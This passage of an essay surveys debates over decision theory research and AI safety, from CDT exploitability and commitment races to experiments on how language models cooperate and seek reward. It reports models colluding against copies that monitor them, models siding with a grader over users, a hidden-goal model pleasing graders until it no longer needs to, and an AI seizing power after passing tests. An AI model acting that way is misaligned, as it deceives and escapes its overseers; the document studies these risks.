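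Now suppose the agent can rewrite itself only after the copying, and the copy can do the same. If the copy will cooperate with probability *p*, the agent expects 2*p* from becoming a cooperator and 2*p* + 1 from remaining a defector. It therefore remains a defector, the copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1. The agent's preferences are the same before and after the copying, but afterward its choice no longer causes the copy's.

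Soares and Fallenstein concluded that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow whatever plan had the best causal consequences as judged at the moment of rewriting. This is the odd rule Bensinger cited against CDT, and it does badly in any Newcomb-like problem that has already begun. Soares and Fallenstein thought EDT had a similar instability.

An agent that does badly in only a few problems left over from its past can still be exploited, because anyone who has its original source code can create new problems of this kind at any time. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein called retro blackmail, a researcher has the original code of a wealthy AI. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million to deactivate it, but will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. Before the researcher decides, the AI has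 a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays.

It should take the chance, because the researcher would foresee the rewriting from the original code and leave it alone. A CDT agent would turn the chance down, because the researcher's prediction depends on its original code and nothing it does now can affect that prediction. If the researcher has predicted payment, the virus is coming anyway, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An agent that was certain of being blackmailed would even spend $49 million to avoid the rewriting, since it would still save $1 million.

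### The $9.99 offer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. In a discussion on Facebook in 2018, Yudkowsky imagined a CDT agent playing against an agent with a logical decision theory, his name for the family of theories that includes FDT. The second agent predictably refuses any offer below $9.99:

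| CDT agent's offer | Response | CDT agent keeps | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| $9.98 | Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| $9.99 | Accept | $0.01 | $9.99 |

The CDT agent takes the refusals as given and offers $9.99, because a cent is better than nothing. The opponent refuses lower offers because it has worked out that the CDT agent will do this.

The opponent gains by insisting on $9.99 only if the proposer gives in. Suppose the proposer would never offer more than $5, whatever the opponent threatened. An opponent who predicted this would get $5 by accepting and nothing by holding out, so it would accept. An FDT agent making the proposal would treat the prediction as depending on its own decision procedure, so it would stand firm. A CDT agent doesn't take this dependence into account. The opponent has already settled its policy by the time the agent makes an offer,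 so standing firm would only cost the agent a cent.

Cohen, a researcher arguing with Yudkowsky, asked why the CDT agent could not replace itself with a firmer agent before meeting such an opponent. Yudkowsky answered that the opponent would have predicted this decision and would still demand $9.99 from whatever the CDT agent built. The CDT agent also treats that demand as fixed. A successor that refused it would earn nothing and one that accepted would earn a cent, so the CDT agent builds one that accepts. Yudkowsky thought such an opponent could take nearly all the gains from any trade.

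The argument works only if the opponent bases its policy on the original agent. If the opponent waits to inspect the successor, building a firm successor causes better treatment, and a CDT agent can recognize this. Linda Linsefors, who joined the discussion, asked how the opponent would know where the successor came from. A successor that could hide its history, or pass as an agent that had never used CDT, might avoid exploitation.

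MIRI's preferred theories can lose in a similar way. Soares and Fallenstein described a game in which a person and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the person perfectly. The person knows this and writes 9, so the agent's best option is to write 1. Soares and Fallenstein found it uncomfortable that being better at prediction could make an agent poorer.

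If the first agent to commit wins, every agent has a reason to commit quickly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The "Commitment Races" problem* warns that agents may commit too early, sometimes with disastrous results, and that building an AI and letting it modify itself may start a race to commit. In the ultimatum game, a proposer committed to offering one cent and an opponent committed to refusing anything under $9.99 would both get nothing. Even if truly rational agents might find a way to avoid this, the AI systems people build might not.

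### Michael Cohen's objections

Michael Cohen works on AI safety and agreed with MIRI about most other things, but he thought there was a more than 99% chance that an aligned superintelligence using CDT would turn out well. He wanted researchers to move from decision theory to problems such as how an AI can keep pursuing a goal when its model of the world changes, which is the difficulty in Soares's diamond example.

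One of Cohen's objections was that the exploiter might never exist. If the CDT agent is the first AI of its kind and has no limits on its abilities, it can stop anyone from building a rival that could exploit it. Even with a more limited AI, Cohen would call the outcome a success only if the AI prevented dangerous rivals. He argued that once developers know how to build an AI that can do this, they gain nothing more from a better decision theory.

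This is a good answer to the fear of a later rival on Earth, but it is less convincing if several AI systems become powerful at about the same time and have to bargain. Others worried about agents too far away for anyone on Earth to affect. Two distant civilisations that reason alike might cooperate like twins in a prisoner's dilemma, each promoting the other's values in its own region, but a CDT agent and its successors would never take part. Someone who thinks that most of the value in existence lies in regions we can't affect could regard this as a catastrophic loss. A defender of CDT replied that people should first make sure not to destroy the part of the world they can affect.

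Cohen also doubted that anyone could say which agents count as a CDT agent's successors. If every agent that appears after a CDT agent has existed counts, everybody is already a successor, because some people have followed CDT. If only those that share the CDT agent's goals count, an AI with human values would still qualify, because some of those people had human values. If only those that a CDT agent made on purpose count, along with everything those successors made on purpose, one causal decision theorist among an AI's designers would be enough to make the AI a successor. On each definition, an AI might be exploited whatever decision theory its designers gave it.

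Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, so opponents would exploit it because of its behavior, not its ancestry. Cohen thought Son-of-CDT could be almost any algorithm, depending on which opponents the CDT agent expected to meet. Soares and Fallenstein's version of the argument avoids part of this dispute, because their blackmailer only needs to predict from the original code whether the agent will pay, without classifying anyone as a successor. However, their argument supports only a narrower worry about opponents who knew the agent before it changed. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if an opponent punishes agents merely for their origins, and they don't expect any decision theory to do well on such problems.

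Yudkowsky also conceded that developers could plausibly use CDT for the first very capable AI, which he thought should do a limited task that stops anyone else from destroying the world. They would have to keep it from thinking about things remote in space, time or probability, from becoming superintelligent in every field, and from freely modifying itself. He still wanted them to understand the better theory, partly so they would know which restrictions were necessary. He compared them to programmers choosing how to sort a list. He would trust a programmer who understood the more complicated method and chose the simpler one because it was easier to debug, but not one who chose it because it was the only one they understood.

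### Eli Tyre's question

The early Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, imagined a "seed AI" that would improve itself until it became superintelligent. It expected many of the seed's components to be flawed, and the AI to find and replace them. About fifteen years later, in a discussion on LessWrong, Eli Tyre asked why decision theory had to be right from the start when everything else could be fixed along the way. If the institute's researchers could see that an agent was exploitable, he argued, a seed AI should be able to see it too.

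Soares and Fallenstein had answered a version of this question by arguing that a CDT agent judges every proposed repair by CDT, so it rejects repairs whose benefits don't come through causation. This assumes that the AI uses its decision theory to evaluate that same theory, which people don't always do. Someone can follow CDT for years, read an argument about the twin prisoner's dilemma, and decide that CDT is wrong.

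Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, digital currencies and decision theory, wrote in reply to Tyre that the seed AI should ideally solve decision theory for itself "by doing good philosophy". In 2019 he had called it potentially dangerous to devote superhuman amounts of computing to anything except philosophy. He thought any theory people came up with might have a flaw that others could exploit, and it seemed better to have the AI look for improvements first.

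Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of plan in 2012. He doubted any proposal to have an AI answer a philosophical question that its makers couldn't answer themselves, though he did not think this was impossible in principle. In his view, a philosophical problem is hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, not because it requires a well-defined calculation too long for a human mind. Anyone who knew the procedure could probably find the answer with little computing power. To illustrate, he asked readers to imagine somebody announcing a program that would solve the problem of free will after a thousand years of processor time.

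This is the unlimited-computer test again, and it connects the fear of exploitation to deconfusion. If people don't know what makes a decision theory correct, they can't check an AI's solution, and more computing power won't help them. Yudkowsky's objection is weaker if people already have a procedure that they can't describe. Dai thought they plausibly did, because their way of doing philosophy might eventually correct its own mistakes, even though they don't follow a decision theory that would lead them to the right one. An AI could consult human philosophers without its designers understanding how philosophy works, or follow an explicit method if somebody managed to write one down.

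Someone objected that if people can't verify that an AI's decision theory is sound, they can't trust the AI to repair it either. Dai answered that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw, so no amount of checking could rule out every flaw in the finished theory. He hoped that small errors in a method of doing philosophy would matter less, because the method could correct them. He still thought an AI that did philosophy badly was a serious risk, mainly because it might make subtler mistakes than choosing CDT. For example, it might weaken its bargaining position by simulating another agent for too long, which would give the other agent an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favour. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether AI systems' philosophical competence will lag behind their skill at mathematics and coding.

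In his 2019 list of purposes for decision theory research, Dai included the uses described earlier and two others. He thought the research could teach people about the nature of rationality and philosophy, and put human rationality on firmer foundations. He did not expect it to produce a correct theory for programmers to build into a superintelligence, or to show that some AI was free of flaws. In his view, the danger of exploitation is a reason to study decision theory, but the work doesn't have to be finished before anyone builds a superintelligence.

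Another reply to Tyre was that decision theories may resemble values more than factual beliefs. Intelligent agents that start with different beliefs about the Moon will tend to agree after enough observation. A CDT agent and an EDT agent might never agree, because each would revise itself by its own standards and reach a different theory. Developers might then have to treat decision theory as they treat goals, and build an AI that avoids relying on any theory people might reject after further thought.

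Others thought this went too far. Probability theory brings most reasonable starting points together, even though someone who gives a hypothesis zero probability will never come to believe it. Decision theories may also converge within broad classes, but nobody in the discussion could say how many classes there are or which of them real AI systems would fall into. One participant said that such questions came up in nearly every conversation about AI strategy, and compared lacking an answer to working without probability theory. A sceptic replied that people need only basic facts about the existing theories, not a new one, to predict what AI systems will do.

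### Whether MIRI changed its reasons

Dai recalled the original concern as being that a superintelligence might give in to threats or fail to cooperate with other AI systems unless people fully solved decision theory before building it. Bensinger denied that fear of a badly programmed AI had ever been the main reason for the research. Texts from the period support parts of both accounts.

One participant in a discussion from before 2013 understood MIRI's reasoning to be that an AI with a faulty decision theory might still work, but one that people could trust with great power ought to have a correct theory. This account is second-hand, but it fits MIRI's aims. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem of making AI friendly. He described the mission as "just go do it", by finding people who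 could map out all the theoretical problems in the way. An organisation that expects to solve the whole problem has a practical reason to care whether the resulting AI can be exploited.

Soares and Fallenstein gave both reasons in one paper, which MIRI first issued as a technical report in 2014. They wrote that CDT "sometimes fails in dangerous ways" and used retro blackmail to argue that an AI would not repair itself. But they gave understanding as their goal at both the beginning and the end of the paper. They made the argument about self-repair in reply to the suggestion that the problem could be left to the AI.

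Soares and Fallenstein also considered whether, if the problem proved too hard, an AI could work out which decision theory people would have chosen with more time to think. Its makers would still have to trust it to choose well, and the two researchers were not sure that the decision theory of the time was good enough even for that.

The two reasons coexisted by 2014 at the latest, four years before the strategy update that defined deconfusion. Their relative importance probably changed. By 2018 Yudkowsky was willing to use CDT in a limited first AI, which made a finished theory less necessary but did not weaken the case for understanding. Bensinger's denial is defensible for the 2014 paper, where exploitation is a supporting argument. It is harder to accept for the earlier years, when some people close to the institute evidently thought a powerful AI would need the right theory.

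Dai has also suggested that decision theory became central to AI safety largely by luck, because Yudkowsky happened to be interested in it. As evidence, he pointed out that AI companies where Yudkowsky has little influence seem to have little interest in decision theory as part of AI safety. Academic philosophers study decision theory but have shown little interest in Dai's updateless version. Someone who disagreed thought these questions become obvious to anyone who thinks seriously about digital minds, which can be copied and simulated.

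### Language models and Newcomb-like questions

None of these arguments shows that a real AI would start with CDT. Language models learn from text and feedback, and nobody programs a decision theory into them, so researchers have tested which theory they favour. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, including some with answers that all decision theorists accept, to measure how well a model understands the subject, and others on which followers of CDT and EDT disagree, to measure which theory it favours. They found in 2025 that more capable models tended to favour EDT, and Anthropic reported the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

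The trend is strongest among Anthropic's models, where the correlation between capability on these questions and rejecting CDT's answers is 0.97 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). It is 0.55 among OpenAI's models and 0.8 across all the models tested. But the Anthropic models' attitudes correlate just as strongly with their release dates, so something else that changed over time, such as the training data, could be responsible.

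Some of the questions also measure more than decision theory. In one example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an assistant notices that a machine learning program will produce an agent that acts more in line with CDT than with EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn the program's author. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as favouring CDT. But a model that favoured EDT might also answer no if it thought an assistant had no duty to raise such a technical point.

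Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested choices instead of opinions. They had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten decisions from each model at every level. When they left out similarity altogether, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With the scores, the models behaved very differently from one another:

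| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises gradually from never to always |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Jumps sharply from never to always |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more at high scores |

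The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. In their written reasoning, some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and then had to guess what the other player would do otherwise. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, a model should cooperate above 50% if it expects the other player to defect in those cases, but only above 75% if it expects the other player to do the opposite of what it does. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT does, and defected even at 100%.

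Kundu and colleagues used another language model to sort the written reasoning by the arguments it contained. The models considered their own payoff throughout but rarely the players' combined welfare, so those that cooperated seem to have done so because they expected to gain. This result doesn't show whether they reason more like EDT or FDT, since both recommend cooperating with a twin. XOR blackmail would distinguish the two theories, because an EDT agent pays and an FDT agent refuses.

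These results make a pure CDT agent seem a less likely starting point, but they don't show that the models are hard to exploit. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Models that read each other's reasoning also tended to judge that they were very similar to each other. An opponent could exploit such a model by claiming to resemble it and then defecting, without knowing anything about Son-of-CDT.

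Cooperation between similar models can also be dangerous. Developers sometimes use one copy of a model to monitor another, and the monitoring fails if the copies collude against the developers. When safety researchers at AI companies discuss decision theory, they are often more worried about this collusion than about a model defecting against its copies.

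## Whether theory has to come before building

The developers of these language models had no general theory of agents. MIRI had long said that people could build powerful AI without one, but that they couldn't make it safe without clearer concepts. Several people who shared MIRI's fear of a catastrophe disagreed, for different reasons.

### Dewey's odds

Daniel Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. He published his assessment of MIRI's programme in 2017, after the foundation had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down the case for it. He agreed with much of that case, including that CDT and AIXI are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he put the chance that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to advanced AI systems at about 25%.

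Dewey looked for a case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped someone design a real AI system, or predict or repair its behaviour, and found none. AIXI came closest to what MIRI wanted, but nobody seemed to have applied it to a working system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that it inspired them, but he thought this made a much weaker case than a direct application would. Someone could perhaps describe a neural network as a crude approximation of AIXI's way of learning, but that might not help anyone work out why the network fails. Rice and Manheim take his point to be that even an exact theory of rationality might not help with alignment.

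Dewey also counted the lack of enthusiasm among AI researchers against the programme. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student, along with its own advisers, to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews suggested that other technical work would do more to reduce the risks. He treated the indifference of most philosophers differently, blaming it on social dynamics and poor communication. From conversations with the very few philosophers who had seriously studied MIRI's decision theory, he concluded that it was a significant advance.

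His final estimate was a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help developers if people did little other alignment research, and 10% after accounting for the other research people would do. He was most hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He still wanted to fund some of MIRI's work, because hardly anyone else was likely to.

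Soares replied that he worried about early design decisions that look small but are hard to reverse. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of recording its length at the start. A program that misses the zero continues into whatever comes next in memory, which was still a major source of security holes decades later. Soares thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He considered Shannon, Turing and Bayes better precedents, and said that justifications from probability theory were useful in modern machine learning.

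The example of C shows that a small choice can have lasting consequences, but not that a theory would have prevented the choice. An ancestor of C had recorded the length of each string, and C's designers dropped this on purpose, partly for convenience. Probability theory is a better answer to Dewey, because people do use its axioms when they design AI. He could still doubt that MIRI would find another theory like it soon enough.

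### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 Ngo traced his own doubts to the question of what sort of concept intelligence is. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is essential to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on the animal's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness. He called the attitude that it is more like momentum "realism about rationality", and thought it made people too ready to believe in an ideal decision theory. He pointed out that human reasoning is messy, and so are neural networks, the closest thing to it that anyone had built.

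Demski replied that he also thought rationality was more like fitness, but did not see why that was a reason not to study it. Biologists have a theory of evolution even though fitness may be messy, and he wanted a similar theory for agents. Kosoy added that physicists, biologists and economists all build successful mathematical models on fuzzy concepts. Even momentum has no clear definition in some curved spacetimes.

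Ngo then restated his objection. People can understand how something functions without understanding its nature. An engineer can relate voltage, current and resistance in a circuit without knowing what electricity is, although knowing that it is a flow of electrons explains cases that the circuit rules don't. Ngo now accepted that MIRI was looking for the nature of intelligence, but he thought that studying reasoners in the limit of perfection was the wrong way to find it. He doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining an organism that lived forever and had unlimited children. "Perfect fitness" may be meaningless even though "fitness" is not, and the same may be true of "perfect rationality".

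Demski partly agreed, but he said his field had inherited the idea of a perfect reasoner from older theories and was trying to make it more realistic. For instance, MIRI's method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements is about how a reasoner with limited time can improve its beliefs. Ngo answered that if the ideal makes no sense, approximations to it may not be worth much either.

Some of the puzzles survive this objection. CDT and EDT disagree about Newcomb's problem even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time, so the disagreement doesn't depend on a perfect predictor. The objection is stronger against Troll Bridge, where the agent is certain of everything it can prove.

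Ngo has since written that his position had moved "dramatically" over several years, and that he now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised. He would even treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. The objection has therefore lost its best-known advocate, although his change of mind does not show that intelligence has a simple theory.

### Deferring to people instead

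Christiano also expected good reasoning to be messy. AI researchers had often studied how people solve a problem and tried to write down an idealised version of the method. The success of deep learning suggested that systems usually do better when they learn their own methods.

Christiano's more important disagreement with MIRI was about how much an AI's makers have to settle in advance. He wanted to build systems that defer to people, and he thought such a system could start with the wrong decision theory and do little damage, because its users would correct it. It would not need a perfect model of human wishes either, since even a very crude one implies that the user would object to being killed. Christiano pictured the right behaviour as the centre of a wide crater. A system that starts anywhere inside will do things like asking its user what to do, and will gradually reach the centre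 as a result. If he was right, alignment requires much less precision than Beth needs to get her rocket to the Moon.

MIRI's researchers had two replies. One was that a wrong decision theory could do harm before anyone corrected it, for example by making an AI vulnerable to blackmail. Christiano thought people might make such mistakes about as easily without AI, so he considered the danger a separate, less urgent problem.

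The other reply was that training hides confusion instead of removing it. Jessica Taylor set out this argument in a 2017 summary of the dispute, and Soares confirmed that it was close to his own thinking. Suppose a network learns to guess which mathematical conjectures are true. It must have some way of handling logical uncertainty, but its makers understand logical uncertainty no better than before. They can't say that the system reaches its answers as a sensible person would, so they lack one good reason to trust it when nobody can check those answers.

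Christiano accepted much of this. He agreed that hard problems call for systems that choose their thoughts and actions to bring about results, and that training can produce such a system without anyone understanding it. He even wanted research in MIRI's style on how rules of reasoning carry over to questions without quick feedback. But he thought people should begin with existing techniques, because they are concrete enough to study and because work on them matters most if powerful AI arrives soon.

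His crater is useful only if training produces a system that tries to defer. A system that acts deferential only while people are watching would be outside it. The disagreement is therefore partly about what training does, and experiments can provide evidence about that.

### How much people can build on a rough theory

Shah, who thought that rough theories become unreliable when people extend them, compared theories to the layers of a computer system. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the circuits underneath. Search engines depend on many such layers. If each of five layers works 90% of the time, and they fail independently, all five work together only 59% of the time. If each works 99.99% of the time, all five work together 99.95% of the time.

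Rice and Manheim turned this into a definition, calling a theory precise if it can support at least two further layers and imprecise otherwise. Doctors can infer from the theory of evolution that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, which is a single step. Shah thought that MIRI's theories, which are about agents in general, were at least two steps away from the AI systems people build.

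Demski answered that biologists had built on fitness. The theory of kin selection explains why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. In its simplest form, a gene for helping spreads if

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Demski thought that people could be confident in a system without predicting it in detail. Experts in computer security, for example, rarely have an exact model of the attacker. They look instead for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that a rough theory of agents makes it hard even to state such assumptions for a trained network.

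Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher outside MIRI, thought people could build on a theory if they could measure its errors. For example, transistors sometimes fail, but computers keep working because their designers allow for it. He also pointed out that causal decision theory, game theory and probability theory contributed a lot to the development of programs such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go. David Manheim made a similar point about economics in a comment on riceissa's post, which he later helped turn into the survey. Economists may do better by modelling people as rational agents, which they know is unrealistic, than by using more accurate psychology, because they have some idea how wrong the simpler model is. For MIRI, this would mean knowing how far a trained network departs from an ideal agent, which nobody has a way to measure.

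Shah was more optimistic about three mathematical plans that Kosoy described in the comments on the same post than about MIRI's programme, because each plan is about the AI that people will eventually build. The best plan was to define alignment mathematically and find a practical algorithm with a proof, or at least very solid evidence, that it is aligned. Failing that, people could prove that an algorithm too slow to use is aligned, then build a practical one that imitates it. The least ambitious plan was to develop a theory good enough to describe every way a system might fail, and to give informal reasons to think that a particular algorithm avoids those failures. But Kosoy said her plans drew on research about counterfactuals and embedded agency, so some of MIRI's questions may be steps in a plan that Shah found promising.

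He expected the first powerful AI systems to be not much more capable than people, and thought researchers could make them safe by working directly on machine learning. Those systems could then help with the theory before anyone built something far more powerful. He found it plausible that aligning the later systems would require the depth of understanding MIRI wanted.

Rice and Manheim say the case for making MIRI's research the top priority depends on machine learning safety research being unlikely to succeed. Demski more or less accepted this. He was pessimistic about finishing the theory in time, but he was so much more pessimistic about managing without it that he worked as if it could be finished. His position therefore depends on a forecast about other people's research as well as on claims about the nature of agents.

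### Engines, satellites and the atmosphere

Technology has often come before the theory that explains it. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. Only in 1824 did Sadi Carnot show that every heat engine has a maximum efficiency, which depends only on the temperatures it works between. In modern terms, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, it is

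1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

An engine that takes in steam at 100°C (373 kelvins) and cools it to 30°C (303 kelvins) can turn at most 1 − 303/373, or about 19%, of the heat into work. Newcomen's engines converted about 1%. Engineers had spent a century improving their machines without knowing how much more efficient they could become, and Carnot then tried to explain the machines they had built.

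Because of their ignorance, boilers burst throughout the nineteenth century, and an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people in 1865. But survivors could examine the wreckage after an explosion, and in the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran government-funded experiments to find out why boilers burst.

Shah gave satellite navigation as an example of a technology that could not work without theory. The clocks on the satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, as Einstein's theory of relativity predicts, and light travels more than 11 km in that time. The theory saved engineers a lot of trouble, but they could have found and corrected the error without it. In 1977 a team launched a test satellite with the correction switched off, watched its clock for about three weeks, and saw it gain almost exactly the predicted amount.

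The clearest case of theory having to come first is a question the physicist Edward Teller raised in 1942: whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei and set the atmosphere burning. No small test could settle this, and a large one that ignited the atmosphere would have killed everyone. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, and after further calculations the first test went ahead in 1945.

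Calculation can also fail. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers survived to correct their mistake, but they would not have survived if Bethe had left out a reaction that mattered.

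In each of these cases, what people had to know in advance depended on whether they could survive a failure and study it. Learning from a failure also requires noticing it. German forces used the Enigma cipher machine throughout the Second World War without realising how much of their traffic the Allies were reading, because a broken cipher looks the same to its users as a secure one.

When an AI model deletes the wrong files, engineers can find out why, as they can when a boiler fails. Soares feared an AI that behaves well in every test and then seizes power, a failure people would discover too late to undo. Dewey agreed that earlier systems would not show such a failure. But he thought that if a lack of basic understanding was going to cause many kinds of trouble, some informative failures would probably come early, and researchers looking for them would understand what they meant. Shah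 conceded that MIRI's strategy looks better if everything has to be right before a sudden jump in capability, because people can't gather as much evidence beforehand.

Physicists could answer Teller's question by 1945 only because they already had good theories of nuclei and radiation. MIRI says that no comparable theory of minds exists. So the comparison supports waiting for a theory before taking a fatal risk, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will develop one in time.

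### What people have learned from trained systems

The premise that people can build capable AI without understanding it has proved true. As Dewey expected, nobody explains today's leading models with MIRI's formal theories. MIRI had hoped that clearer concepts might let people build a different kind of AI, one whose beliefs and reasoning they could follow, but the leading AI companies kept training large networks instead.

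Researchers can now experiment on trained systems, however, and some of their questions resemble the ones that Soares could not state properly in 2018. One is what a model is aiming at. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. This might teach the model to be helpful, or to please whatever is grading it.

A model that wants a high score is hard to tell apart from one that is trying to do what its user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns that its grader prefers one way of writing a loop in a program, and starts writing loops that way. It may want a high score, or it may have inferred that the user has the same preference. To separate the two motives, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models on invented documents that stated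 as fact that the grader wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted another. They then observed whom the models obeyed. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and the later versions sided more often with the grader.

This is deconfusion by experiment. It replaces a vague question about what a model wants with one whose answer can be measured, and it needs neither a definition of agency nor a decision theory. It does involve a counterfactual, what the model would do if it believed something else. But the researchers are outside the model, so they can change its beliefs and observe what it does, as Alexei can press another button in his video game. They avoid Emmy's difficulty of working out from inside the world what would happen if she acted differently.

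The result also bears on Christiano's crater. Reinforcement learning alone seems to have moved this model away from deferring to people. The result does not show what happens when developers also train for deference, as most try to do.

Theory has followed the experiments, and some of it comes from the very science that Ngo used as his example of a messy one. In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for how selection changes the average value of a trait. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged, it is

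change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) ÷ average fitness

"Cov" stands for covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. The equation uses observed fitness, so nobody has to derive fitness from an animal's anatomy to apply it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived the same equation for language models under reinforcement learning, where training shifts probability among a model's possible answers much as selection shifts the frequencies of genes.

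Suppose half of a model's answers to programming questions pass their tests. The model boasts in 30% of the answers that pass and in 10% of those that fail, so it boasts in 20% of all its answers. Training rewards only passing, and raises the share that pass from 50% to 80%. If nothing else changes, the model now boasts in

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

of its answers. In Price's terms, a passing answer has a fitness of 1.6, because it has become 1.6 times as common, and a failing one has a fitness of 0.4. The average fitness is 1 and the covariance with boasting is 0.06, which is the rise of six percentage points. Nobody rewarded boasting. It spread because it happened to go along with passing. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the equation closely tracked how traits changed in real models during training.

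Other researchers have used mathematics to study when reward-seeking itself should spread. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which more varied training makes this more likely. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that works on that round's task. Each kind of task has its own trick, which starts with 100,000 times the weight of a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. After twenty rounds on one kind of task, both have doubled twenty times, so the trick keeps its lead. With one round on each of twenty kinds of task, each trick doubles only once, while the general strategy still doubles twenty times. That multiplies its weight by about a million, making it roughly five times as heavy as any trick.

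In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework, which makes the same prediction for training that uses a fixed amount of computing. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents the framework as a way to quantify training pressures that people had mostly discussed qualitatively, and the researchers tested it on real models. As with steam engines, the machines came first and the theory afterwards. The theory also describes what training selects for, and would be just as useful without any knowledge of Newcomb's problem.

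Direct work on models has also had some success. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction improved its models' scores on many other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which also became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. Their results on other models were much weaker, and they suspected that their artificial training data was not good enough for those models and that newer ones had less room to improve. These results support Shah's hope that people can make early systems safer without a theory of agents, but nobody yet knows why the method works better on some models than on others.

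All these methods learn about a model from its behaviour, which may not reveal whether the model is secretly working towards a lasting goal. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research judged that current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval and have no such hidden goal. But he warned that a model with one could behave in exactly the same way. It would have reason to please its grader until it no longer needed to, so even the test with conflicting beliefs might not reveal the goal. Schoen expected this ambiguity to become the central problem as companies train models on longer tasks.

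This is close to Soares's argument that tests can't replace a theory of how a system thinks. But that theory doesn't have to be about choice. If researchers could read a model's goals from its internal workings, they might tell the two kinds of model apart without settling what a rational agent does in Newcomb's problem.

### Whether AI can do the conceptual work

Shah's plan depends on AI systems helping with the theory, which Soares did not believe they could do in time.

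AI has become very good at mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI has since moved on to research problems.

Reinforcement learning improves these models particularly on tasks where a program can verify the result, as Soubki and colleagues note. Mathematics suits this kind of training because a computer can check a formal proof. Nobody has a similar check for whether a question is worth asking or a concept is good.

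Research on decision theory involves proposing definitions of "if I did otherwise" and looking for cases in which they fail, such as Eisenstat's Troll Bridge. Looking for these cases is largely mathematical, so a model that is good at proofs could search for counterexamples to hundreds of definitions, and a computer could check each counterexample. Work that took MIRI's small team years might then take weeks, which would weaken the premise that the research has to start long before powerful AI arrives.

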